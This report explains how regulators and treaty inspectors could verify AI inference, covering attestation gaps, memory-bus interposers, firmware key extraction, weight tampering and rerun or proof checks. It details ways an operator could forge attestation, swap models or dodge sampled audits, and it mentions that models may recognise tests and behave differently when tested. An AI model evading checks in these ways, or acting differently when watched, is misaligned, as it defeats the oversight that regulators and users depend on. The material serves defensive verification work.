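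The same model weights can give different replies if the tokenizer, hidden system prompt or randomness setting changes, or if the safety filter is turned off. A format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) therefore lists a model's weights, configuration files, tokenizer and datasets together, with a hash for each file and one signature over the whole list. The signature authenticates the files, but showing that a particular machine loaded them requires an attestation.

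A measurement is complete if everything that can change the program's behaviour is either in the hash or checked by code that is in the hash. A routine choice can easily make a measurement incomplete. Gramine, the software that Laminator uses to run Python in an enclave, lets developers mark files as "trusted" or "allowed". The enclave's hash covers trusted files, but the enclave reads allowed files without checking them. If a developer marked a filter's settings as allowed, the operator could switch the filter off without changing the enclave's hash. Attested tests have a similar problem with randomness settings. PAL\*M's definition of a test does not list these settings among the hashed inputs, so a verifier has to confirm that the measured program sets them to fixed values.

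Such gaps arose in WhatsApp's private AI service, which summarises users' messages in CVMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Meta designed the service so that its own engineers could not read the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits examined it in February 2025, before launch, with full access to the source code. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

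Two of the eight came from inputs that the launch hash did not cover. The CVM read a settings file from a disk that the host supplied, after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have used a setting to make the CVM load extra code and copy out the messages. The CVM also accepted tables from the host that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. An insider could have listed invented devices in those tables to reach memory that was meant to be private. In both cases the user's phone would have received a valid report with the expected hash. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta now restricts what the settings may contain and uses a new bootloader to verify the tables during the measured start-up.

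The auditors also tested a program in the CVM that compared weights and prompts with their published hashes. When they altered one of the files, the program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. The launch hash was still correct because it identified the published software, which contained the bug. Meta also fixed this.

The published hash for a set of files also left out the file names. Someone could therefore have renamed the files to replace the prompt for long conversations with the one for short conversations, without changing the hash. Hess and colleagues rated this low severity. Their detailed entry marks it unresolved, but their summary counts it among the issues Meta resolved.

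Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes a high-severity finding that the servers running the language models did not verify NVIDIA's attestation of their GPUs. Without that check, the confidential virtual machine's report is no evidence that the device running the model is a genuine GPU in confidential mode. The auditors recommended another review once Meta had finished building the check.

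Trail of Bits concludes that these were faults in the implementation, not in TEEs themselves, and that other deployments are likely to repeat them. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues, partly fixed four, including two of high severity, and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. The audit team had six people, 12 engineer-weeks and access to the source code, which few outside verifiers will get.

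### Public logs of approved software

A phone cannot determine from an unfamiliar hash whether the software is trustworthy. Meta therefore registers the hash of each approved CVM image in a public log that Cloudflare maintains, and nobody can remove an entry. The phone is supposed to accept only images in the log. An insider can still run a malicious image, but must first leave a permanent record of its hash in the log.

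The auditors found that two safeguards this deterrent depends on were missing. The phone did not check which log an entry came from, so an insider could have registered a malicious image in a test log that nobody was watching. Entries also never expired, so an insider could have gone back to an old image after researchers published a flaw in it. Meta fixed both problems.

A harder problem is that outsiders cannot rebuild the images from public source code. They can download an image and confirm its hash, but must then search the compiled software for a malicious change that could be a single instruction. Meta has partly addressed this with automatic builds that record which source code went into each image. The log also covers model weights, but only reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement may examine the weights. The public can see that the weights have changed, but must rely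 on those reviewers to learn whether the change matters.

Comparable records of weight custody are at an earlier stage. The Weight Custody Manifest, which appeared in September 2026, has a public demo, but the demo runs on synthetic evidence, so it cannot show whether reports from real machines would pass the same checks.

### After the program starts

Even a complete launch measurement covers only the software as it was when it loaded. An attacker who finds a suitable bug can take over a running program without changing its code. A common method is to overwrite a return address, which is the stored location where the program resumes after finishing a subroutine. The program then jumps to instructions the attacker has chosen from the program's own code. Researchers have shown that this works on GPUs, where it leaves the hash of the loaded program unchanged.

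Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code. The verifier prepares a map of all permitted jumps in advance. A measuring agent logs the program's jumps as they happen, and the verifier checks the log against the map. Researchers first developed this technique for ordinary processors. In *WarpGuard* (2026), Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, extended it to programs that use a processor and a GPU together.

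A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and logging every jump in every thread would fill its memory. But the GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time, so WarpGuard keeps one record per warp.

WarpGuard monitors the point at which the processor hands work to the GPU. At this point, an attacker could alter a GPU program before it loads, replace it with another genuine program, or change the number of threads it runs with. For example, an attacker could replace a robot's obstacle detector with a legitimate model for another task that rarely reports an obstacle. Separate logs from the processor and the GPU could both look normal after such a swap. WarpGuard therefore links each GPU program to the place in the processor's code that launched it, and checks the launch against a list of the programs and settings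 allowed there.

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested a prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices. The prototype detected a reproduction of the published GPU attack. They describe the overhead as moderate across a set of benchmarks and eight AI inference workloads. The prototype works on compiled programs, so a verifier can use it with commercial AI libraries whose source code is secret.

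WarpGuard would need considerable changes before it could help the regulator. It assumes that the operating system, GPU drivers and measuring agent are trustworthy, which is reasonable for a robot under attack through its sensors. But a dishonest data-centre operator controls all three unless they run inside a CVM. WarpGuard is also not designed to detect injected code, even though NVIDIA GPUs can execute code from memory meant for data.

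Control-flow attestation can also miss changes to an AI model's weights, because a typical neural network runs the same instructions whatever numbers its weights contain. If someone altered the weights in memory, as Eclypsium did in the attack described earlier, the program could follow the permitted path and still produce dangerous advice. A fresh hash of the weights would reveal the change.

### What a perfect score allows

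Suppose all of this works. The regulator's hazard test has 3,000 requests, the approved model handles every one safely, and a TEE signs the result. Suppose also that the requests are independent random draws from the kind of request the regulator is worried about. If the model fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance of 3,000 safe replies in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when

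*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

Passing all 3,000 trials bounds the failure rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a perfect score would be less than 5% likely at any higher rate. When there are no failures, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. One failure would have raised it to about 0.16%.

A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 10,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. It also gives someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts about a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply.

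Lowering the bound to one failure in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a failure. In one of PAL\*M's tests, Llama translated 3,003 sentences in about two hours on one H100. At that speed, 30 million trials would take more than two years on one GPU, or about 20 hours on 1,000. A government could afford the machine time, but writing 30 million independent hazardous requests and judging the replies would be much harder.

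Trials need to be independent because near-copies add little information. If a test uses 60 rewordings of each of 50 requests, and the model treats all rewordings of a request alike, the 3,000 trials provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 6%.

The calculation also assumes that the operator did not choose which result to show. A model that fails on 0.1% of requests has a 5% chance of a perfect score on one test. If the operator ran 20 tests with freshly drawn questions, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 64%, and that run would carry a valid signature. Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss the same problem for single replies, and suggest that verifiers either publish random challenges that expire or accept only statements about whole chat sessions. For a safety test, the regulator could have the operator commit to the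 model's hash, then draw the questions itself and allow only one run.

Even with these precautions, the bound does not cover types of requests that the test left out. If 1% of real requests are of such types and the model fails on half of them, it will fail 50,000 times in 10 million requests. A model could fail this often and still have a perfect test score with a valid signature. People who want help with a weapon are especially likely to send requests that the test left out, because they can keep changing their wording until something works.

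The bound also fails if the model recognises the test, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that models are learning to do this. The 3,000 trials would then measure only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Its failure rate in ordinary use would remain unknown, and more trials of the same kind would not help. A regulator could remove some of the clues by mixing test requests with real traffic and sending them through the same measured program that serves customers. PAL\*M's prototype used a standard testing program instead. Even with the serving program, the model could still recognise a test from the questions.

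## How physical access, firmware and key custody defeat attestation

A signed hash or test result is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signed it. The verifier has to assume that nobody has opened the server, that the chip's firmware protects its secret key, that no other device in the machine can rewrite the memory in use, and that the chip maker certifies only keys belonging to real chips. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested the first three assumptions on commercial hardware and found that each one failed on some machines, while outsiders cannot test the fourth.

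### A device on the memory bus

A CVM keeps most of its data on memory modules that plug into the server's main board. The processor encrypts this data before it leaves the chip. In 2025 two research groups attacked the encryption with interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot.

The encryption has a weakness that Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies as a major cause of these attacks. If *k* is the key, *a* the address and *m* the data, the memory module stores

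*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*)

and nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. The same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext every time. Someone watching the connection can't decrypt *c* but can see when a value repeats, and those repetitions can give away a secret key while a program is using it. Intel's older chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Intel gave this up on servers in order to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*.

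The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with DDR4 memory, and both require someone to install the device by hand. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory while the machine is running, which gives the attacker access to memory that the processor should protect. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe its interposer as low-cost and note that it evades the start-up checks for such duplicate addresses. WireTap only observes memory traffic and builds a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data. Among Intel processors, both attacks were specific to third-generation Xeons, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025).

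TEE.fail, which the WireTap researchers and their colleagues published in October 2025, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The attacker has to install the interposer and control the server's operating system, and a data-centre operator can do both. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. According to a description in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

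The researchers broke attestation itself on Intel processors by extracting the key that Intel certifies for each machine, from machines with Intel's fully trusted "UpToDate" status. Anyone with such a key can use any computer, even an unprotected one, to sign a report about any software. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a CVM. AMD's reports come from a separate security processor, so this result does not by itself let an attacker forge them. It still puts attested test scores at risk, because an operator who stole a signing key created inside an enclave could sign any score.

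Chuang and colleagues also bypassed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. The processor's report should have exposed the substitution, because it covers the software that collects the GPU's report, but they had forged the processor's report. They then ran a chatbot interface and a programming notebook with no TEE protection, and both passed attestation. An operator could use the same weakness to show a regulator the approved model and filter while running something else.

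Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel replied that it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel had indicated to the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the encryption circuits, so a full repair needs new silicon. In September 2026 Sakurai judged that waiting for such a repair was still unrealistic.

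Software can reduce the leak by mixing a changing counter into each block before the processor encrypts it, but every program with secrets would need the change, not just Intel's attestation software. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this by taking a private key directly from an application's enclave on Secret, a blockchain network. That key gave access to the network's master key.

### Who can live with the exclusion

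Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Vendors describe narrower protection in their product literature. In *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, for example, NVIDIA promises to keep models from administrators, hypervisors and host operating systems, all of which attack through software.

A company renting servers from a large cloud provider can often accept this risk because it chose the provider, which has a reputation to lose and keeps its machines in locked cages under cameras. A technician trying to fit an interposer would have to reach the right rack unobserved. The customer still needs confirmation that its report came from a machine in that building, since a forged report could come from anywhere.

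In a treaty inspection, the excluded attacker is the party being inspected. A state can practise on spare servers and easily afford the $1,000 cost. Gloria Z calls this kind of key extraction relatively low-hanging fruit in a treaty setting. The inspector can't detect the forgery from the report itself, and the vendor can revoke the stolen key only after learning of the theft.

The inspector can make cheating more laborious by requiring a different processor identifier for every declared server, so that one stolen key covers only one server. But a state could easily do the extra work. A site with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, and extracting their keys at three minutes each would take about 63 hours, plus the time to fit and remove the devices.

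A vendor's threat model describes the attacks it promises to withstand, but vendors sometimes fix attacks outside it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the company's security processor that AMD considers outside its threat model, yet AMD released firmware against the attack in December 2025. New firmware could address that problem but cannot replace the memory encryption.

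### Certificates for the machine's owner

These attacks require someone at the machine, so proof of who manages it has some value. Chuang and colleagues observe that TEE services began moving to checks of this kind after the disclosure. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of each of its processors. The verifier checks the ordinary attestation and then confirms that the processor's identifier matches the certificate. This added about five milliseconds in a test on Intel TDX.

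Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly but cover only Intel processors. AMD can issue a registered cloud company its own key for signing reports, but other organisations apparently cannot get one. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of processors and their locations, and its members witness machines in person and vote on additions. Another approach ties the report to a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component. This adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and introduces the module's own vulnerabilities.

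All these schemes rely on whoever runs the building to keep the hardware physically secure. Sakurai explicitly leaves out attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, and under a treaty those attackers would include the state being inspected. An inspectorate could instead issue the certificates itself, after examining and sealing each server. A key stolen from an unlisted machine would then be useless, because its identifier would not match any on the list.

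But the state may have had the processor for months before the inspectors arrived. If it extracted the key then, the identifier would match and the forged reports would pass. Sakurai suggests resetting the attestation secrets when a machine enters service, where the hardware allows it, and leaves resettable identifiers to future work. Without a reset, the inspectorate would need custody of the processor from the factory onwards.

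### Old firmware and the fused secret

Insisting on recent firmware only works if a machine running an old version cannot pass itself off as updated. AMD enforces the rule with a chain of hashes. The chain starts from a root seed in the chip's fuses, *s*₂₅₅, and each later value is the hash of the one before it:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = Hash(*s*ᵢ)

Firmware with security version *v* gets a secret derived from *s*ᵥ. The values for older versions are easy to compute from *s*ᵥ, but computing *s*ᵥ₊₁ would require reversing the hash. An attacker who breaks an old version can therefore sign reports only as that version or an older one.

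The scheme fails if anyone learns the root seed. In May 2026 Shen and Qin published an attack that extracts it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace the firmware in its flash memory, which a server's remote-management computer can provide. The attack requires no physical access or special equipment. The attacker can then produce a validly signed report for any firmware version.

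In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, AMD calls the first step a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. AMD told the researchers that the second step needs no action because it depends on the first. That answer is reasonable for an owner keeping intruders out of an updated server, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the owner, because the owner can reinstall the old firmware, take the seed and then claim to run the newest version. The start-up code that accepts the old firmware is in permanent memory, so AMD cannot correct it on chips already sold. A cautious verifier would reject reports from Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

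Administrators could also exploit other flaws in AMD processors. A faulty signature check let a local administrator load malicious microcode. On some Zen 5 products, a missing check let an administrator redirect traffic between the processor and other devices, which could compromise a CVM's integrity, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. In February, AMD (2026) disclosed that a privileged attacker could enable a debugging interface on the chip, a flaw it rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. AMD responded to each flaw with new firmware or microcode, and for the microcode flaw, a CVM can use the attestation report to confirm that the fix is present. The Milan attack is worse because it makes that confirmation unreliable.

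Physical access to the chip also threatens the fuses. Shen and Qin recount that in 2021 Buhren and colleagues used carefully timed disturbances of the power supply to load their own firmware on three generations of AMD's security processor and extract its secrets. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that a researcher called Kate has since used a related method on the chip design behind NVIDIA's A100 accelerator. With a small microcontroller board, she wrote fuses that NVIDIA had locked and restored memory that NVIDIA had disabled on a cheaper card.

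Kate did not extract an attestation key, and the design predates NVIDIA's confidential mode. But her result weakens the assumption that only the manufacturer can set a chip's fuses. She also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the board, which suggests that such attacks will require less expertise than they used to.

### Other computers inside the server

A server contains several small computers that its users rarely notice, including a baseboard management controller, which lets staff operate the machine remotely, and a data processing unit (DPU), which helps to run the data centre. In October 2026, Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that started from these components and altered a model's weights so that it gave dangerous medical advice. The attack requires network access to one of the components and requires the protections mentioned earlier to be disabled, but it doesn't require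 physical access. The change takes less than a minute, Scripps News reports, and the user sees no sign of it. The researchers also made a model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

A model in memory was no longer guaranteed to stay as it was when it loaded. NVIDIA pointed to memory protection and replied that the scenarios contained nothing the industry didn't already know. Eclypsium's position is compatible with that reply, since it accepts that protections exist but says their effect depends on how operators configure and use them.

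Eclypsium sells security products for this equipment, so it has a reason to publicise the danger. But Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration, and two outside experts whom CNN consulted found the results credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the attack fundamentally the same as others in which a device reads or writes main memory directly. An attacker may not find it hard to get in, since a team at NVIDIA found 18 vulnerabilities in one firmware package common on management controllers.

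Confidential mode should close this route, so a verifier who wants assurance about the weights in use should require a report that the mode is on.

Memory can also change without help from another device. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells lose charge and flip from 0 to 1 or back. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that researchers used this to gain control of the whole computer, again without physical access. After an earlier version of the attack, NVIDIA had advised users to turn on error correction, which reduces performance by about 10%, but the researchers found that error correction only slows the newer version. Restricting which parts of main memory the GPU can reach helps more. So far they have demonstrated the attack on the RTX 3060 and RTX A6000, which are not the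 accelerators that run the largest models.

### The chip maker's keys

The attacks described so far work on one machine at a time. But someone who controls a chip maker's certification key can sign valid reports without having a chip, and so could fake any number of accelerators on an ordinary laptop.

Chip vendors may also be able to impersonate a real chip. Sakurai notes that the vendor knows a processor's attestation key or the secret behind it, which is how it can issue the matching certificate. If those records leaked through a break-in, a dishonest employee or a government order, whoever obtained them could sign as any chip listed in them. No public evidence shows that such a leak has happened at a maker of AI chips, but outsiders could not easily detect one.

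This risk matters most to a government that suspects a rival has influence over the vendor. Gloria Z thinks that it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors based in one country, and that key custody is the hardest part of trusted hardware to accept.

### Possible remedies

**Several independent signers.** Splitting trust among several parties helps only if all of them sign the same claim. Today's attestation already involves two vendors, but the processor's maker vouches for the CVM and NVIDIA vouches for the GPU. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of controlling each vendor's keys, independently. If either set of keys is enough to cheat, the chance of a successful forgery is

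1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%

If two vendors each had to confirm every measurement, the adversary would need both sets of keys, and the chance would fall to 0.05² = 0.25%. TEE.fail shows the weaker arrangement in practice, because one forged processor report was enough to misuse a genuine GPU report.

Adding the machine owner's certificate doesn't solve this. The verifier compares only the processor's identifier, so a dishonest vendor could put a listed identifier in a certificate for a new key. A real second signer would need its own way to measure the chip. Even then, the 0.25% figure holds only if the signers are independent, and one government may have power over both, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies.

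A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns the tiny manufacturing differences between chips into a value particular to each chip. The chip can derive its secret key from that value, so the manufacturer doesn't need to choose a key or keep a copy. Gloria Z names this as a way to bind an identity to a chip without simply trusting the vendor.

Generating the key on the chip protects against stolen key records, but somebody still has to vouch that a given public key came from a real chip of the right design. If the vendor does this alone, it can register a chip that doesn't exist. Inspectors could watch the registration at the factory, but they would also need to know that the circuit has no hidden way to export the key. On-chip generation also doesn't protect a key that later passes through weakly encrypted memory, as Intel's did.

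Tamper resistance stops or delays an intruder, while tamper evidence leaves a trace for someone to find later. Hardware security modules, which many organisations use to guard cryptographic keys, have anti-tamper mechanisms. In a comment on Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs argues that protecting a whole computer from physical threats would require similar mechanisms. These are hard to fit to an AI server because it needs cooling and repairs. Another reader points out that memory sits in slots so that technicians can replace it.

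Seals are cheaper and allow inspectors to authorise repairs. But a seal has to record every opening, because a stolen key remains useful after the interposer has been removed. Tampering is also discovered only when somebody checks the seal. In Gloria Z's example, an operator who secretly uses 1% of a large site takes about 100 days to reach the treaty threshold, so monthly checks would catch it in time. If the operator diverted the whole site, it would pass the threshold in about 28 hours. Seals can deter a state that fears exposure but will not stop one that is prepared to be caught afterwards.

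Inspectors can look for interposers, check seals, count servers and compare processor identifiers with a register. The other remedies depend largely on these inspections. Inspectors cannot tell from a processor's appearance whether somebody has copied its key or whether its circuits match the published design. Access to the vendor's factory would help, but as Gloria Z notes, people would then have to trust the auditor instead of the vendor. Rival states would each need their own inspectors, or a joint team they both trust. Open chip designs would give those inspectors something to compare the hardware with.

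The table assumes a machine in confidential mode, except where it states otherwise.

| Adversary | What the attestation still supports |
|---|---|
| Outsider or other tenant without administrator rights | The chip is genuine, it loaded the reported software, and the data stays private, barring an unpatched flaw |
| Intruder who controls a management controller or DPU | The same while memory protections are on. With them off, only what the machine loaded, since the model may have changed afterwards |
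| Dishonest administrator without physical access | The same as for an outsider on patched hardware. On EPYC Milan, the processor's report is no longer reliable evidence of its firmware or software |
| Employee with physical access to one Intel server | Nothing reliable about that server. Reports from others survive if the verifier checks each processor's identifier against a trusted list |
| State that owns the data centre | That a chip with this identity exists or once existed, if the vendor's keys are safe. Claims about software depend on custody, seals and inspection |
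| Anyone who controls the vendor's certification key | Nothing, not even that the chip exists, unless an independent signer has confirmed the same claim |

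## Checking that the declared computation was performed

A verifier who doubts a chip's signature can check the computation instead. The regulator in the opening example could run some of the operator's requests through the approved model on its own machine and compare the replies with the operator's. It would then depend much less on the operator's chips. With a cryptographic proof, it could check the computation without rerunning the model.

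### Rerunning a random sample

The operator records every request and reply, along with the random seed used to sample the reply. At the end of each day it sends the regulator a commitment, a hash covering all the records and the model's weights. The operator can't change a record without changing the hash. It builds the hash as a tree, so it can later reveal a single record and show that it belongs to the committed set. The regulator then picks records at random, checks them against the commitment, and reruns the requests on hardware it trusts.

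Suppose a fraction *f* of the records are false. A randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − *f*, so *k* independent choices are all honest with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the records are false and the regulator checks 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The formula doesn't include the total number of records. For an operator that handles 10 million requests a day, 300 checks cover 0.003% of that day's requests. A rerun also takes less hardware time than the original, because the model had to generate the reply one token at a time, while the regulator already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times.

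Sampling works well against an operator that substitutes a cheaper model to save money, because the operator has to do so often to make it worthwhile. Sampling needs far more checks to catch rare violations. If one record in a million is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding a false record, and a 95% chance would take about 3 million checks.

The regulator must draw the sample after the operator has committed. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measured the speed of an attack that is possible if software derives the sample from the commitment alone. The operator can make a false commitment, see which parts the sample would include, and try again until the sample misses the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small language model. At that speed, an operator with a 5% chance of escaping detection on each attempt would need about 20 attempts on average,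 or a quarter of a second. The sample therefore has to depend on a random number that nobody knows until the commitment is on record, and the regulator must allow the operator only one commitment per period. The regulator also has to treat a refusal to reveal a record as a failed check.

These checks cover only the workloads that the operator declared, because the regulator cannot select a record that doesn't exist. Undeclared work on known chips requires other measures.

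The regulator also needs the weights and the users' requests, which the operator may not want to hand over. Baker and colleagues suggest small trusted clusters that both sides secure physically. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead has the client rerun blocks of inference or fine-tuning inside a TEE, which protects the model's secrets but brings back the weaknesses of attestation.

### Why honest reruns differ

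Computers usually store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10^8 gives 10^8 again. The order of an addition can therefore change its result:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

A neural network adds up thousands of products to get each intermediate value, and a GPU divides that sum among many threads. The order of addition depends on the type of GPU, the software, and how many requests the server is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. Mixture-of-experts models also route each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and other people's requests can affect which ones a token uses.

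The differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two candidates have almost equal scores. A different token changes the input for every later token, so the rest of the reply can diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one prompt 1,000 times on the model Qwen-3-235B and got 80 different replies, even though the model always took the highest-scoring token. A regulator that only checked whether replies matched would therefore accuse honest operators.

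One remedy is to remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab showed that GPU programs can give identical results however requests are batched, as long as the model, software and device stay the same. The regulator can then demand an exact match, which leaves no margin of error for a dishonest operator to exploit. But the regulator needs the same type of chip as the operator, and the operator has to serve customers with the reproducible software. Many services use several types of GPU and their own optimised programs, so most practical schemes accept small differences.

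### Setting a tolerance

The regulator can stop small differences from growing by feeding the operator's reply into the model rather than generating a new one. It then compares the two computations at each position. It must still decide how large a difference to accept.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from the model's last hidden layer, the final set of intermediate results before the model scores the possible next tokens. Once every 32 tokens, the operator saves the 128 largest values, encoded in 258 bytes. It saves the largest because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. The verifier recomputes the values and compares their exponents, which set each number's size, and their mantissas, which hold its significant digits. For 16-bit models, the verifier rejects the computation if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the differences between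 mantissas have a mean above 10 or a median above 8.

In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly changed the system prompt, at least 67 differed, and when they swapped the model, at least 125 did. Their thresholds therefore produced no false alarms and missed none of the changes. But they chose the thresholds after analysing error figures from these tests, so the result shows a wide gap for changes this large, but does not establish a zero error rate on other hardware.

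Smaller changes are harder to detect. The researchers could distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit arithmetic only by a small margin. TOPLOC also fails to detect when an operator writes the reply with a small model and then runs the finished text through the large one to obtain the right values, because the saved values don't show which model wrote the text.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that used TOPLOC to check text that untrusted machines had generated for a model to learn from. The machines' operators were rewarded for valid work and penalised for invalid work, and they did not know in advance which batches the validators would check.

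Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of tokens as well. Many language-model servers add random noise to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. If the operator and verifier share the random seed, they can generate the same noise. Let *l*ᵢ be the verifier's score for token *i*, *g*ᵢ its noise, and *T* the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise matters. If the verifier would have chosen token *v* but the operator reported token *c*, the discrepancy is

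*δ* = (*l*ᵥ + *T g*ᵥ) − (*l*꜀ + *T g*꜀)

The discrepancy for each token is zero when the tokens agree and small when they nearly tied. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier caps each discrepancy at a fixed maximum, averages them over a batch of tokens, and compares the result with honest runs on several types of GPU.

The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and measured detection while allowing at most 1% false alarms. The method scored above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) at detecting a model compressed to 4-bit weights, using no more than 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the operator stored the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits.

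Deviations were harder to detect with the 30-billion-parameter model. When the honest runs came from different GPUs, the average discrepancy did not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked randomly between the two top tokens 1% of the time. Other ways of combining the scores restored good detection. The researchers had also excluded one widely used program from the honest group for this model, because its results differed about as much as those with 8-bit working memory. Someone has to decide which differences count as honest, and accepting larger differences makes cheating harder to detect.

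False alarms also limit what the regulator can conclude from a sample. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest operator has a 95% chance of failing at least one of 300 independent checks, by the same formula as before. An honest operator would average about three failures, compared with about six for an operator with 1% false batches if the test caught them all. But an honest operator would have six or more failures about 8% of the time. For a single failure to be strong evidence, the false-alarm rate has to be far lower. At one in 100,000, an honest operator would have a 0.3% chance of failing any of the 300 checks. Such a rate seems realistic for detecting a swapped model, given TOPLOC's wide gaps, but not yet for detecting every small change, given Karvonen and colleagues' harder cases.

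Some designs also check only sampled parts of each computation, which leaves further gaps. *TensorCommitments* (2026) lists what its checks omit, including unselected layers, unsampled values and any deviation within the tolerance. *IMMACULATE* (2026) has the server prove how far its scores for each audited request differed from those of the advertised full-precision model, so the auditor sees the size of the deviation as well as whether it passed.

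### Proofs that need no rerun

A customer of a closed model has no copy of the weights, so it cannot rerun the model to check a reply. A cryptographic proof can still convince the customer that the reply came from weights matching a published fingerprint. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a prover claims that *Y* = *WX*, where all three are large square matrices with *n* rows. Multiplying *W* and *X* in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

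*Yr* = *W*(*Xr*)

which takes about 3*n*². If *Y* is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, the test passes with probability at most 1/*p*. This test, known as Freivalds' check, still requires the verifier to have *W*. Proof systems remove that requirement by having the prover commit to the weights and then answer randomly chosen questions about them, with evidence that each answer fits the commitment. They handle steps other than multiplication with lookup tables.

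Checking equations modulo a prime *p* can let a cheat pass off a wrong calculation as correct, because two sides that differ by a multiple of *p* are equal modulo *p*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime slightly below 2^31 because GPUs handle numbers of that size quickly. The system therefore also has to prove that no intermediate quantity is large enough to cause such a difference.

Solberg's comparison shows how far proving has advanced.

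| System | Model | Text in one run | Proving time and GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 803 s, A100 | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s, H100 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, RTX PRO 6000 | No |

Ong and colleagues greatly overestimated how long zkLLM takes. They wrote that it would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token reply and 18 days to validate it, because they multiplied its times of 986 and 803 seconds by the number of tokens. According to Solberg, the 986 seconds is for a one-time commitment to the model, and the 803 seconds covers 2,048 tokens together. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that verifying a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model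 takes only 2.36 seconds.

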